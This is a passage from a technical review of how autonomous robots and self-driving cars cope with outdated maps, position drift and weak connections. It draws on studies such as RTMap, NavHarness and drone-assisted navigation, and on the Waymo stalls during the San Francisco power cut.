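To check a map, the software draws it as it would look from the car's front camera. It stacks this drawing with the real image and a set of labels for the road surface, and a network classifies the result as "changed" or "unchanged". Real changes were too rare to train on, so the researchers edited correct maps, for example by deleting a crossing or adding a bicycle lane. The best network scored 84 per cent on such artificial changes but only 73 per cent on real ones, where guessing scores 50. (The score is the average of the accuracy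 on changed scenes and on unchanged scenes.)

A network that received only the map, with no picture of the street, also scored 84 per cent on the artificial changes, but 54 per cent on real ones. It had learned to recognise signs of editing, such as lopsided crossings, which is another case of shortcut learning. A high score on artificial map changes is therefore poor evidence that a method works.

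The best network also flagged 26 per cent of unchanged scenes. Lambert and Hays estimate that a car is in a changed square about 0.0055 per cent of the time. At these rates, only about one alarm in 6,500 would be correct. Lambert and Hays acknowledge that the method is not accurate enough to use on a vehicle. It also assumes that the car's position is known, so it cannot distinguish a map error from a position error. The method does not cover temporary changes, such as the closed lanes that Waymo's cars drove into.

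*RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines calculating the car's position with detecting map changes. Its network receives camera images and the nearby part of the stored map, which represents each lane line or crossing as a chain of points. The network moves each chain towards the place where the images show that line or crossing. If the images support a chain, the network gives it high confidence and the software counts it as matched. The software treats low-confidence chains as outdated. The network also has spare slots for anything new. The software then calculates the car's position from the matched chains alone.

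Leaving out the outdated elements cut the average sideways error from 16.3 to 12.5 centimetres and the error along the road from 69 to 63 centimetres. This confirms that map errors make the position estimate less accurate.

RTMap was much less impressive at detecting changes. On real recordings with added or removed crossings, it scored 57.4 per cent, against 54.1 for Lambert and Hays's method. Lambert and Hays's method scored far lower here than in its own paper, so the two tests evidently differ and their scores cannot be compared. RTMap recognised 48.9 per cent of changed scenes and 66.0 per cent of unchanged ones. It therefore missed about half the changes and wrongly flagged about a third of the unchanged scenes, which makes it a weak basis for deciding whether to trust a map.

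Once the software has detected a change, it still has to correct the map. To test this step, Lin and colleagues created over 2,000 outdated versions of more than 800 three-dimensional city scenes, with about 23,000 artificial changes. They gave the software the true location of each change in the images, so their scores don't measure detection. The typical error was 3 centimetres when the software deleted objects that had gone, but 11 to 12 metres when it added missing objects from camera images, using three different networks that turn pictures into three-dimensional shapes. Each network also failed completely on 6 to 14 of the 239 scenes. A robot could not plan a path around an object with an error that large. Lidar should do much better because it measures distance directly.

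### Overhead maps off-road

Off-road robots rarely have a street map, and their prior maps usually come from satellites and aircraft. Parts of these maps go out of date at different rates. A hill may keep its shape for decades, while a stream bed that was dry in an August photograph may be full in March. Trees also hide the ground from overhead cameras. Some laser pulses from an aircraft reach the ground through gaps in the leaves, but fewer do under dense canopy.

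A map can also be misaligned. If a satellite image lies three metres too far east, a trail 2.5 metres wide appears entirely among the trees beside it. To the robot, this looks exactly like a three-metre error in its own position. It can't easily tell the two apart by matching its own view to the image, because such matching seldom works in forests.

*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues, July 2026) uses overhead maps to plan long routes. A network combines satellite images, terrain heights and reflections from aerial lidar, and the roads, trails and waterways in the public map OpenStreetMap. It learned mainly from 1,130 kilometres of drivers' GPS tracks, two-thirds of which lay more than five metres from any mapped road or trail. The satellite image determines how much weight the network gives to the lidar data in each cell, so the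 network can rely less on lidar under dense trees. The researchers collected data in different seasons and converted everything to one coordinate system. They did not vary the age or alignment of a map, so the study doesn't show how quickly an overhead map becomes less useful.

Researchers tested the maps with a Warthog, a large wheeled robot, at up to 2 metres per second on two sites in Texas that were not in the training data. The robot drove each of four routes twice, once with the long-range plan and once with only its short-range planner.

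| | With overhead map | Short-range planner only |
|---|---|---|
| Extra distance compared with a human driver | 5.5% | 13.9% |
| Interventions on four routes | 2 | 14 |
| Distance per intervention | 876 m | 135 m |

Ignoring an imperfect map can be more dangerous than using it. On one of these routes, the flat ground beyond an embankment was out of the sensors' view, and without the overhead map the robot climbed the embankment and came dangerously close to a lake. The researchers did not attempt three other routes without the map because of hazards such as quarry edges, which are easy to find from above but hard to detect from the ground.

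On one of the longer routes, the robot came to a heap of sand that was not on the map. The short-range planner detected the blockage and stopped the robot. The software then marked the heap's estimated location as ground to avoid if possible and calculated a new route to the goal from the robot's position. The robot drove around the heap and reached the goal without further help.

This is a sensible response to a wrong map, but the heap was an easy case. It stood above the ground, where the sensors could detect it, and the robot was moving slowly enough to stop. A washed-out section of track would have been harder to detect. The procedure also relies on the map being at fault. If a plume of dust had stopped the robot, the software would have marked an obstacle that wasn't there, and with a position error of three metres it would have marked the wrong spot. A mark that never expired would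 keep the route closed after someone had removed the heap. Viswanath and colleagues note that their fixed maps cannot account for temporary obstacles or seasonal change, and propose updating the maps with the robot's sensor data as it drives.

### The map whose origin had moved

A robot that works in one place for days also has to remember what it has learned about its map. *NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with a simulated household robot. A general-purpose AI model controls the robot by looking at its camera images and calling software tools. SLAM software builds the map, and the model can save named markers on it, such as "freezer room". A route-preview tool reports whether the robot can reach a marker. At the end of each simulated day, a separate session of the model condenses the day's records into notes for later use.

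The SLAM software started each day with a new origin, but the old markers kept their coordinates. One morning, the marker for a rug was 16 metres from the rug. In another house, the robot was only turning on the spot when its map of 127 square metres was replaced by a nearly empty "floor 2" with no markers. The route preview had just shown the kitchen as reachable, 12.5 metres away, but now showed it as unreachable.

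By the fourth day, the model had identified the fault, writing that "the map origin, not the furniture, had moved" and that the robot's position was fine. But it tried to record this in a file it had no permission to edit, and the write failed. The surviving records mentioned only an unreachable marker and a route by landmarks. The next day's note therefore included the instruction "Ignore the preview, walk in by landmark" without the reason for it. This advice was meant for the moment after a restart, but it had become a general rule to ignore route previews, including correct ones.

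In that house, the problem led to extra steps, one restarted search and one failed task. On the fourth day, the model also called the route preview four to eight times per task.

The model treated a shift of the whole map as a series of local errors. In the three houses that Zhao and colleagues examined closely, it re-placed an existing marker 78 times, 45 of them because the coordinates had changed. After each overnight reset, it recorded the cause as drift or a wrong floor. Checking two or three old markers together would often have revealed the real cause, because they would all have been off in a consistent way while the distances between them stayed the same.

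In another fault, the map was correct but the position was wrong. When the SLAM software lost track of the robot, it sometimes reset the position to the origin. Once, after such a reset, the position readout stayed frozen while the camera images kept changing, and the model correctly relied on the images. The camera was the second sensor that distinguished a position error from a map error.

Mistaken trust and mistaken distrust both hurt the robot's performance. In one task, the robot went about 100 steps out of its way by following an old marker. In another, the model rejected a marker that was accurate to 6 centimetres because of a note that the marker had drifted before. This second mistake did little harm because the notes also contained a good route by landmarks. The robot arrived in 94 steps, compared with 317 for a version without such notes.

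Discarding the map altogether was much worse. On a standard set of 2,669 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the model, clearing the map after each task cut the success rate from 81.5 to 68.9 per cent and increased steps by 32 per cent. In a longer test across 36 houses, the notes raised success from 72.8 to 80.5 per cent despite their errors. For the moved origin, the best policy would have been to distrust all saved coordinates after a restart until the robot had checked a few markers, and then use the corrected map.

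Nothing in these houses moved, so the errors came from the robot's coordinates and records. In a real house, furniture would also move, and the model would have to tell whether a chair had moved or the origin of the robot's coordinates had shifted.

### Letting confidence fall with age

A robot can store a separate confidence for each part of its map and lower it as the information gets older, instead of trusting or distrusting the whole map. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (Qian, Du and colleagues, October 2026) applies this method to a wheeled robot with a camera on its arm.

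Each patch of open floor has two numbers, α and β, which roughly count how often the robot has found the patch occupied and how often it has found it free. The estimated probability that the patch is occupied is α/(α + β). If both start at 1 and the robot finds the patch free 18 times, β rises to 19 and the probability is 1/20, or 5 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 5 percentage points.

While the patch is out of view, both numbers move back towards their starting values. At each update,

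α_new = (1 − ρ)·α + ρ·α₀,

and the same for β, where ρ sets the speed of forgetting. With ρ at 0.1, β falls from 19 to about 3.2 after 20 updates. The probability that something now stands there rises to 24 per cent and the uncertainty to 19 points. The planner can still use the patch, but it has a reason to check it first.

The robot also stores a probability that each mapped object is still where the map shows it. Observations that match the object raise this probability, and mismatches lower it. If the probability falls below a threshold, the software treats the object as changed and rebuilds that part of the map. The probability also falls when the robot has not seen the object for a long time, as if it had recorded a few mismatches. The method can assign a lower starting probability to objects that often move, such as chairs, but the experiments used the same starting value for every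 object.

Tracking whole objects helps when the robot can see only part of one. If the visible edge of a cabinet is 30 centimetres from its mapped position, the other end has probably moved too. The software therefore lowers the confidence value for the whole cabinet, including the hidden side. If the map treated every cell separately, the hidden side would keep its full confidence value.

### Choosing where to look

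Confidence values show where the map is doubtful, but a robot has no time to check everything. Qian and colleagues' robot uses its arm camera to check the places that matter most for its planned path. It considers up to ten camera positions and calculates which parts of the map would be visible from each. Leaving out a term for the shape of nearby obstacles, the score of a view is

Σ wⱼ · ½ ln(σ²ⱼ,before / σ²ⱼ,after),

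where the sum covers the visible cells, wⱼ is the chance that the robot will pass through cell j, and σ² is the uncertainty before and after the look.

Suppose the robot has a 5 per cent chance of passing through a cell at a blind corner, and one view would cut that cell's uncertainty to a quarter. The cell adds 0.05 × 0.69, or 0.035, to that view's score. Another view would cut the uncertainty of a cell at the far end of the room to a sixteenth, but the robot has a 0.2 per cent chance of passing through it. That cell adds 0.003, so the camera turns to the corner. The controller gives priority to driving, so it moves the arm only in ways that don't disturb the base's path.

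Qian and colleagues had a robot attempt three loops with each method in each of three real indoor scenes. With their method, it completed all nine loops without a collision. Pointing the camera at a spot further along the path worked in six. The robot completed three loops with a fixed camera, three with random views and three with a version of the method that used only the map's uncertainty, all in the easiest scene. That version tended to point the camera at unexplored areas far from the robot's path. At a sharp turn between L-shaped walls, the full method mapped 73 per cent of the occupied space, while none of the others mapped more than 31 per cent.

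These results are good evidence for checking the path first. But nothing in the scenes moved, so the results show how well the robot finds obstacles it has not yet seen, not how well it notices that a known obstacle has moved.

There is less evidence on outdated maps. In a simulated corridor, the researchers moved the boxes on the left before the robot's second loop and those on the right before its third. Each time, the camera turned more often towards the side that had changed. Confidence fell for one box, and the software then found its new position. Confidence also fell for another box, but not far enough to trigger a correction. The researchers had stopped confidence from fading with age, so this test shows only the effect of mismatches that the robot saw.

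They also moved a large shelf between four visits to a real office. The robot updated the map each time and switched between passing the shelf on the inside and on the outside. This shows that the whole system can work, though four visits are too few to estimate how often it would fail. Outdoors, the robot would also need to look much further ahead, because a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second would reach a blind corner before an arm could move a camera around it.

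### A map made minutes ago

A robot's own map can be wrong even if it is only ten minutes old. Suppose a robot walks a 200-metre loop through a wood and its odometry drifts by 1 per cent. When it returns to the start, it places the trunks there two metres from where it first mapped them. If it then compared its new measurements with the map, it would wrongly detect that trees had been felled and new ones had appeared.

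As in Rønning and colleagues' tests, the residuals stay small on the way round the loop because the newest part of the map drifts along with the robot. The mismatch appears only when the robot sees an old part of the map again, and it grows with the distance travelled since the robot recorded that part. Trunks from the last few metres still match, those from halfway round are about a metre off, and those from the start are two metres off. If the wood itself had changed, the errors would not follow the order in which the robot mapped it.

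Looking around more can even make such a map worse. In the scene with the L-shaped walls, Qian and colleagues' robot found far more of the real obstacles than the other methods did, but only 71 per cent of the space it mapped as occupied really was, compared with 90 to 98 per cent for the others. The researchers attribute the false obstacles to drift and sensor noise. Each extra view adds real objects to the map, but in the wrong place if the robot's position estimate is off.

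A correct loop closure removes the drift from the robot's path, but the software must also redraw the map to match. In NavHarness, obstacles already on the map stay where they were when the SLAM software corrects the path. In the wood, this could leave a phantom trunk in the middle of a three-metre gap. Software can avoid the problem by storing each scan with the point on the path where the robot recorded it, and redrawing the map whenever the path changes. This takes more memory and computing time, and a false loop closure would make the software redraw a good map around the wrong link.

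A robot that has not yet closed a loop can allow for drift by accepting larger differences between what it senses now and the older parts of its map. With a drift of 1 per cent, it would accept a difference of one metre for anything it recorded 100 metres of travel ago, so it would miss a log that had moved by half a metre. X-Racer's moving map avoids most of the problem but leaves no detailed map for the way back.

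## What a robot can do after a warning when no one can be reached

After an alarm about unfamiliar ground, an uncertain position or a wrong map, the software has to choose what the robot does next. The robot can slow down, look from another angle, back up to ground it has already crossed, take another route, stop, or ask for help. The later options usually take longer. Since most alarms are false, it makes sense to start with the quicker options and try the slower ones only if the doubt remains.

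### Matching speed to the view

A vehicle travelling at speed v needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2a

to stop, where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered during the delay and the second is the braking distance. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, roughly X-Racer's processing time, and braking at 4 m/s², a vehicle that can trust its picture of the ground for 30 metres ahead can travel at up to 13.6 metres per second. If it can trust only the nearest 10 metres, the limit is 7.2. The limits fall further on a slippery surface, such as wet grass, where the brakes might manage only 2 m/s².

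| Trusted view | Top speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Top speed, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 13.6 m/s | 10.0 m/s |
| 10 m | 7.2 m/s | 5.4 m/s |
| 5 m | 4.6 m/s | 3.6 m/s |

The shaded ditch in the first example did not fill a whole map cube until the vehicle was about 10 metres away. At 7.2 metres per second, a vehicle could stop at the ditch's edge from that distance, but at 15 metres per second, X-Racer's top speed, it would need almost 36 metres to stop.

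Slowing from 13.6 to 7.2 metres per second for 100 metres delays a robot by about 6.5 seconds. At ten false alarms an hour, the rate Kang and Seo aimed for, it would lose about a minute for every hour of driving. If it instead stopped for five minutes at each alarm, it would lose 50 minutes.

The speed rule helps only if the robot can detect the hazard up close. A log under tall grass may stay hidden until the wheels hit it, so even a close view of that ground is not very reliable. Slowing down can also leave a vehicle without the momentum it needs to get through soft sand or up a steep bank.

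### Looking again, backing up and going round

The robot can resolve some doubts in a few seconds by looking from a second position. When the camera moves, a reflection shifts, and a raised object appears to move against the ground behind it, while a shadow does not. But tall grass looks the same from every side, so the software needs to limit how long the robot keeps looking.

Backing up takes the robot over ground that carried its weight a moment ago. The robot can also turn away from the part of the view that triggered the warning, as a robot using InFeR did. But to reverse, it needs a good recent position estimate and some view behind it. Reversing may also be impossible, for instance if the robot has just dropped down a ledge it cannot climb. A robot that retreats from everything unfamiliar makes little progress, as happened with Pohland and Tomlin's simulated rover when it judged each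 image as a whole.

A robot can also take another route to avoid the doubtful patch. The robot that met an unmapped heap of sand in Texas did this, but it had an overhead map to plan with. Without such a map, a detour leads onto ground the robot has not seen, which may be worse than the patch it is avoiding.

### When stopping is dangerous

A wheeled robot can usually stop and wait safely on firm, level ground with no traffic. It should not stop in a ford with rising water, on a sliding slope, or on a railway crossing. A helicopter can hover, but it needs a reliable estimate of its motion to hold its position, and Ingenuity lost that estimate over featureless sand.

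Waiting also uses energy. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. A robot waiting for an answer in a cold forest could also drain its battery by keeping its computer and radio running.

Engineers of self-driving cars call the state that a car should reach when it cannot continue its trip a "minimal risk condition". Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum standard. Smith says that a car may not qualify as "level 4", meaning able to reach safety without a person, if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote advice when a human driver would not pause there. Similarly, an off-road robot that stops for advice after entering a ford has asked too late, so its software should identify a safe stopping place before the robot starts to cross.

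### What a weak connection takes away

Without a radio link, the robot can't get remote assistance, in which a person looks at its camera images and suggests a path. It also can't use large AI models that run on a server, such as the one that read signs for the robot in the Alps, or receive map updates, such as a warning from another vehicle that a bridge is out.

A poor link delays images much longer than short messages. A 5-megabyte image takes 40 seconds to send at one megabit per second and almost seven minutes at a tenth of that rate. At either rate, a short text message with the robot's position, or a list of points to drive to, would still get through in well under a second. A person can therefore still send the robot instructions when they can barely see what is in front of it.

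*Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes the effort needed to keep robots connected to a server. A user gave a small wheeled robot a mission in ordinary language. OpenAI's GPT-4o, running on a server, received the mission with a text version of the robot's map and returned a series of actions, such as going to a point or mapping an area. Software then checked each action, for example by confirming that the map contained a route to the goal. To maintain the connection, the team used mesh radios, which pass messages from one unit to the next, and carried extra relay units to suitable spots around the site. A 5G or satellite link connected the mesh to the internet.

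The robots completed 12 of 14 missions, but in two of those a person had to take over briefly because obstacle detection had failed. Both failed missions were attempts at the longest task, which averaged 1.2 kilometres, and the causes were lost communication and odometry drift. Fourteen missions are too few to estimate a failure rate, but both problems get worse with distance. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that robots will eventually leave radio range, and that their software should let them work alone for a while and then return to an area with a signal. The robot relies on its position estimate to find the way back, so drift can prevent it from ever regaining contact.

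Other robots can also relay the signal to the one that needs help. In *FlyKites* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a team of robots explores a place such as a cave, where radios work only at close range. The robots meet in pairs to exchange maps, and at least one returns to the operator within a set time. If a robot needs help, the software places others along the shortest path between it and the operator, as far apart as the signal allows. In a demonstration, two robots relayed video and steering commands so that the operator could use a third to open a door. But the operator learns of a problem only when a robot arrives with the news, which may be too late for a robot sinking into mud. The relay robots also have to stop exploring.

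### Choosing where to ask

A robot working alone can plan its requests around the places where it has a signal. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues tested this in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (June 2026), using a simulated indoor robot that received one waypoint at a time from a server, each 5 to 6 metres ahead. At its top speed of 0.22 metres per second, the robot takes about 23 seconds to travel 5 metres, while the server needs about six seconds to produce the next waypoint.

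The planner uses the spare time to pick a good place to send the next request. The signal there must be strong enough for the upload, and the route must later pass through a place with enough signal to receive the reply before the instructions run out. The detour may add no more than four seconds. Once the robot has sent the request, the planner favours paths with good coverage and avoids those that would bring the robot to the waypoint before the reply arrives.

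This method finished between 94.5 and 100 per cent of runs, depending on the distance between waypoints. A robot that drove to each waypoint, stopped and then asked for the next one finished only 33 to 42 per cent. If a waypoint lay in a dead spot, the robot could stand there repeating requests that never got through. Asking every ten seconds finished 78 to 98 per cent, so most of the advantage disappeared when the waypoints were far apart. A version that dropped only the choice of location finished 66 to 91 per cent, which shows the benefit of that choice more clearly.

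The planner had a signal map based on real Wi-Fi measurements, and the simulation used the same map to determine whether messages got through, so the map was never wrong. A robot in unmapped terrain can record signal strength as it travels, but this only shows the places behind it where it could ask for help. Speed also matters, because this robot travels 1.3 metres during a six-second wait, while a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 60 metres.

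### What smaller models give up

A model on the robot itself needs no connection, but it has to fit in the onboard computer's memory. The space it needs is roughly its number of parameters (the values set in training) times the size of each. At two bytes each, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes and one with 7 billion needs 14. Ravichandran and colleagues put the memory of a modern onboard graphics processor at 5 to 20 gigabytes. Storing each parameter in half a byte would reduce the larger model to 35 gigabytes, which is still too much. Such compression also made Runwal and colleagues' model miss most of the hazards on video.

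Ravichandran and colleagues used distillation to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to imitate GPT-4o's plans. On 11 short planning tasks, GPT-4o succeeded every time, while the small model did so 72.7 per cent of the time after distillation and 9.2 per cent before it. Running on a drone, the distilled model completed three of four missions at the first attempt, but it confused a northern parking lot with a southern one. It also often failed to change its plan when the map changed, a serious weakness for a robot that has just received a warning.

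Small models can also detect a cue but misinterpret it. When the researchers had robots look for injured people, a model with 70 billion parameters described blood on a person's clothes and reported an injury, while one with 7 billion described the blood but reported that the person was not injured. This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the trouble small models had with signs in Miki and colleagues' test. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 both date from 2024, so the exact percentages are out of date.

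As a compromise, the large model can divide the mission into simple tasks while the robot is still connected and leave those tasks to the small model. This works for problems foreseeable at the start. If the robot comes across a "track closed" sign an hour later, it has only the small model to interpret it.

### Asking a drone for a better view

A drone that travels with the ground robot can also help. The lidar in the ditch example could see only 20 centimetres down the far wall from 10 metres away. A drone 20 metres up at the same horizontal distance could see two metres down. But a drone has a small battery, so it cannot fly ahead all day.

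*When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe et al., 2026) describes a method that sends the drone only when its view is likely to help. The ground robot's planner simulates 128 possible paths over the next four seconds. It scores each path by its chance of being clear, multiplying (1 − q) over the path's segments, where q is the highest obstacle probability in a segment. Paths that go almost nowhere score zero. If the average score stays below 0.20 for two seconds, the software checks whether better information would change anything.

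For example, if every path crosses two patches of tall grass, each with a 60 per cent probability of hiding an obstacle, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The software then recalculates the score as if each uncertain cell had only a 5 per cent probability of containing an obstacle. The score rises to 0.90, so a look from above could be worthwhile. If a known rock wall also blocks every path, the score stays at zero whether or not the grass hides obstacles, and the drone stays on the ground. When the type of terrain is uncertain, the software uses a simpler test based on how much of the paths' area is affected.

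The check is optimistic because it assumes the best case. The drone may confirm that there is a log in the grass, though even that would be useful because the planner could then search for another route.

Samineni and colleagues compared four policies in simulation, with 180 trials each on routes of 99, 224 and 563 metres.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Average driving time | Average drone flight | Average mission time |
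|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drone | 167 of 180 | 354 s | none | 354 s |
| Drone on request | 178 of 180 | 291 s | 32 s | 323 s |
| Drone maps continuously | 179 of 180 | 256 s | 256 s | 256 s |
| Drone maps the whole route first | 180 of 180 | 255 s | 128 s | 384 s |

Asking only when necessary cut flight time by 88 per cent compared with continuous mapping, and nearly as many runs succeeded. Samineni and colleagues calculate from matched trials that each second of flight saved 2.94 seconds of driving. The averages in the table, which cover only successful runs, give a saving of about two seconds per second of flight.

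The improvement in reliability came entirely from the longest route, where successful runs rose from 48 to 60 out of 60 and average interventions fell from 5.3 to 2.9. On the middle route, the robot reached the goal 59 times without the drone and 58 times with it. The simulation gave the robot its exact position and perfect aerial maps, so the results show the value of asking at the right time rather than the quality of a real drone's answers.

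The field test used a large radio-controlled truck and a four-rotor drone on hilly ground with bushes and dense grass. The runs without the drone needed ten manual interventions over about 2 kilometres of driving in total. In the runs with the drone, the robot requested eight maps and received six, and it could continue after each one. The other two requests failed because of network faults. Samineni and colleagues do not report how many interventions the runs with the drone needed, so the test does not show how many the drone prevented.

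The radio link was the main practical problem. Several radios in the same 900-megahertz band interfered with one another, and reception depended on the antennas' position and direction. The communication equipment overheated in direct sun, and grass and dust clogged the fans of the robot's computer. A drone removes the need for a distant operator, but the robot still depends on a local connection. This drone also aligned its pictures with an existing aerial photograph, and would have trouble seeing the ground under a closed canopy.

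### The San Francisco power cut

A robot can have a working connection and still get no answer in time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but in some cases they first ask a remote assistant to confirm that they can cross. The assistant sends advice rather than taking control, and the car typically then proceeds (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

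Waymo (2026) gives the fullest account of the timing in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Traffic signals began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose far above normal and the answers slowed. The cars wait until someone answers, so some stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Days after the power cut, the company wrote in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut, and attributed the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests.

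Waymo at first refused to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The filing then listed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority misread this as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. Only 829 Waymo cars drove in the area during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. The 1,593 stops also include some caused by ordinary congestion.

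More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. These figures understate the harm, because a car that eventually drives on may already have blocked someone. According to the Transportation Authority, Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. *CA* (2026), a San Francisco Chronicle story reprinted by Mass Transit, describes a text message the mayor sent Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire engine.

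People also had trouble reaching Waymo, as the cars did. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency staff called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A supervisor at the hearing contrasted this with the 30-second limit in state law.

Soon after the power cut, Smith suggested several possible causes, including a loss of wireless service and cars that rejected advice. Waymo's later account points to overload instead, and the long hotline waits fit that explanation.

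### Many robots asking at once

Such a system can fill up quickly. Ten assistants who spend 30 seconds on each request can give 20 answers a minute. If 200 cars each drive for 20 minutes between requests, they send about ten requests a minute, and each gets an answer in about half a minute. If the lights then go out and each car needs an answer after every five minutes of driving, the assistants can keep only 20 × 5 = 100 cars moving. The other 100 stand still, each waiting five minutes for an answer.

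Planning for normal variation would not prevent this, because a power cut makes the cars' requests arrive together, just as one moving shadow can disturb many visual landmarks at once. If the requests were independent and averaged ten a minute, the number would typically vary by about three, so 40 in a minute would almost never happen.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been on duty and none had been helping cars in other cities, each would have had 12 cars to cover in the affected area. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would increase capacity.

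Waymo has reduced how often its cars need to ask for help, rather than relying only on more staff. According to its filing, a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, and the company can mark a whole region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, told the hearing that cars in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. One message to the fleet can therefore replace hundreds of separate answers from staff.

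The change also removes a safety check. Police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the power cut, and a Waymo car mishandled that kind of scene in May 2026. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told the Chronicle that the cars could have avoided the jams if they could have acted without the extra confirmation. The 7,000 crossings support this view. But the published accounts do not give how often an assistant told a car to stay where it was, which is needed to work out how much safety the check provided.

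Critics of Waymo's robotaxi stalls during the San Francisco power outage focused on the lack of preparation. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In a Reuters analysis reprinted by the Cyprus Mail, Koopman called the stalls "a shot across the bow" and argued that regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup staff for a catastrophic failure. Both want additional permit requirements for companies whose fleets pass a certain size. In mid-2026, according to CBT News, NHTSA told autonomous-vehicle developers to fix a "pattern" of interference with first responders and gave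 them until the end of July to present solutions.

More staff would help in an ordinary surge in requests, but an earthquake could also cut the radio link. Each car therefore needs a default action, such as pulling over before it enters the intersection, if no answer comes within a set time. Smith adds that the order of answers matters. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so a system that handles each request separately may first help a car that cannot move until the one in front does.

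A group of off-road robots could face the same problem in a dust storm, when all their cameras fail within a minute and one operator receives every request. The operator could send the whole group a single instruction, such as to halt on the nearest firm ground. A robot that doesn't receive the instruction would need to have it stored already.
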